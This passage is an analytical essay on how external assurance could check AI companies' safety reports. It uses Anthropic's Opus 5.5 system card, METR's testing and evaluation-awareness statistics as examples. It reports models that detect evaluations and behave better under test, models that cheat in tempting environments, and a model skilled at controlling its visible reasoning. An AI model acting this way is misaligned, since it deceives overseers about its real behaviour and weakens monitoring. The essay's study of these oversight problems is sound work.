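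> Based on our procedures and the evidence we obtained, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Anthropic has materially misstated (a) Claude Opus 5.5's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 under the conditions described; (b) the steps Anthropic took under its frameworks to assess the model; (c) the basis for its decision that the model does not have CB-2 capabilities; or (d) the assumptions, reasoning and limitations behind its rating of misalignment risk as low. We give no conclusion on whether the model could help someone develop a novel weapon or whether it will cause catastrophic harm. Our conclusion covers the model and safeguards as released on 22 September 2026. As an emphasis of matter, we note that Anthropic reports that the model often appears to detect evaluations. The model's behaviour in use may differ from its behaviour in the tests we examined.

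A real report would also summarise the assurer's work. Even then, this conclusion would leave a lot unsaid:

- how close the model is to the CB-2 threshold, and whether the threshold is in the right place
- what probability Anthropic means by "low"
- whether a more dangerous model is running inside the company
- whether later changes to the model or its safeguards have made the conclusion out of date
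- everything else in the system card

The rest of the card matters because a company that chooses which statements to have attested will prefer flattering ones. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated. A reader who sees the assurer's name on the card could assume the assurer had considered this result. An engagement on the whole card would prevent that misunderstanding but would cost far more.

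### No agreed measure of catastrophic risk

An assurer of an AI safety report has no common unit, such as the tonnes used in carbon markets, for combining an error in a biology test with a gap in the monitoring of internal use.

More testing would not supply one. If a model completed 2,000 independent scenarios without a serious failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence (roughly 3 ÷ 2,000). At ten million tasks a day, that rate would mean 15,000 serious failures a day. The uncertainty is larger in practice because test scenarios are not a random sample of what people ask a model to do.

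However, a rule for judging errors doesn't have to measure the final harm. Carbon-market verifiers, for example, don't estimate how much damage a tonne of carbon dioxide will do. Anthropic already has a numerical test for automated AI research, which is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic says its internal measures did not show this for Opus 5.5.

A numerical estimate can show that a case is close, even if it doesn't settle it. According to thezvi, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, with a later model than Opus 5.5. thezvi also cites an estimate of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and reports that 32 of 100 refits of the calculation gave 2 or more. An assurer shown those results could not confirm that the company was below the threshold.

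Anthropic then disclosed in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, which also covers acceleration the company expects. It based this decision on future models rather than current ones. If the September threshold had the same wording, an assurer would have had to ask about Anthropic's expectations as well as its measurements. This approach works fairly well for the pace of research, but nobody has proposed an equally convenient quantity to count for misalignment.

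### Materiality when outsiders bear the harm

An error is material if it could affect users' decisions. But a software company that buys Opus 5.5 to write code may not care about an error in a biology test, and the people a biological weapon would harm may never read a system card.

Double materiality addresses the same problem in sustainability reporting. Assurance rules for AI could likewise name regulators and the public as users of the report, and treat an error as material if correcting it could change a decision about a threshold, a safeguard or a release.

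Suppose Anthropic left out one expert's view that the model could replace a specialist. Customers would probably buy the model anyway, but the omission could matter to the CB-2 decision, so it would be material.

This rule should also cover errors that distort comparisons between models. If Anthropic had reported 6 days instead of 8.4 for Opus 5.5 in the weapons exercise, the classification would probably have stayed the same, but the rise to 15 days for Mythos 5.2 would have looked like a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.8.

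### Models that behave differently under test

According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*, Anthropic warned that Opus 5.5 often seems to detect when someone is evaluating it, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the August risk report, the company lists as a limitation of its argument that this *evaluation awareness* may be more common than it believes.

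Anthropic measures evaluation awareness in its automated behavioural audit, which checks a model for bad behaviour in simulated situations. An investigator uses tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test. The shares below come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

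| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour in Mythos 5.2, in either size or direction. For an assurer, that is the missing figure. The Opus 5.5 audit covered about 2,000 scenarios, as Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, reports. Suppose there is one transcript per scenario and that the model behaves badly in 20 of them, or 1%. Suppose also that it behaves well in all of the 720 (36%) where it detects the test.

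If it would otherwise have behaved badly in those 720 about as often as in the other 1,280, its true rate is about 20 ÷ 1,280, or 1.6%. If it would have behaved badly in all 720, the rate is 740 ÷ 2,000, or 37%. The second case is far-fetched, but the share of transcripts does not rule it out.

Paired tests could narrow the range. peralice put two models in an artificial environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative because it took a couple of days and used the wording change that had seemed most telling. The comparison also measures only the effect of an explicit announcement. Fable 5.2 may have treated some runs without the line as tests too, in which case its cheating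 rate in real use could be higher than 34%.

The assurer could also use scenarios that closely copy real work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company now includes some modelled on real incidents. Another check would be to compare test results with logs of actual use. The unannounced re-measurements in Gujarat are a rough equivalent in environmental auditing, although an assurer can't be sure that a model won't detect an unannounced test.

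An assurer can still confirm what a model did in a test, but this effect weakens any conclusion about what the model will do elsewhere. A company that has not measured the effect should expect at least a specific warning in the assurance report, and possibly a qualified conclusion if its claim depends on test behaviour.

### Reliance on the developer

The outside testing of Opus 5.5 shows how much control a developer can have over an evaluation. METR (2026) worked unpaid, had ten business days of access through Anthropic's API, and tested the model's capabilities on five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold and did not assess the model's alignment.

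Anthropic describes METR's external testing as consistent with its decision on automated AI research. That description may be accurate, but a hurried reader could think METR had confirmed the decision. An assurer would ask Anthropic to add a sentence explaining what METR did and didn't check.

OpenAI had more control over METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

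Any assurer depends on its client for records, but it can set conditions before accepting the work and modify or withhold its conclusion if the client breaks them. An AI assurer could ask for a minimum period of access, the right to choose its own tests, and a rule that the developer may correct facts and remove dangerous details but not change the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar distinction between correcting factual errors and influencing findings. They also suggest that firms work together when none has all the expertise needed. An audit firm could lead the engagement and use an organisation like METR as its technical expert, as a sustainability assurer uses a hydrologist.

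An unpaid evaluator has no fee to lose, but it still needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model. METR's critical review suggests that it can resist the pressure to protect that goodwill, at least sometimes. A legal right of access would be safer than relying on evaluators to risk their access and on developers to tolerate criticism.

### Where AI may be easier to assure

METR's comparison of safety frameworks covered twelve companies, while about 7,000 remain subject to the CSRD. A public supervisor could get to know twelve companies well and re-check a large share of the assurers' work.

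The companies publish often, though. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7, with a 244-page system card, as thezvi notes. In February, Anthropic also expected to publish a risk report every three to six months. If all twelve companies released six models a year, assurers would have 72 system cards to check, each perhaps within a few weeks. That is far fewer than the carbon market's 8,704 installations, but few people have the skills to check system cards.

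Tests are easier to repeat on a model than on a factory. Once a plant has burned its coal, the verifier has to rely on meters and invoices. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, and an assurer can give it the same task a thousand times. This only works if the developer also keeps the filters, tools and settings it used in the original test. Exercises with human experts are harder to repeat, because experts are expensive and may remember the answers.

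Developers can also keep much fuller records than most companies have of their suppliers or their effect on a river. An assurer could use software to search every logged output for a particular failure instead of taking a sample, which would make checks on facts and procedures cheaper and more thorough. The logs are less useful for explaining why a model did something. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.
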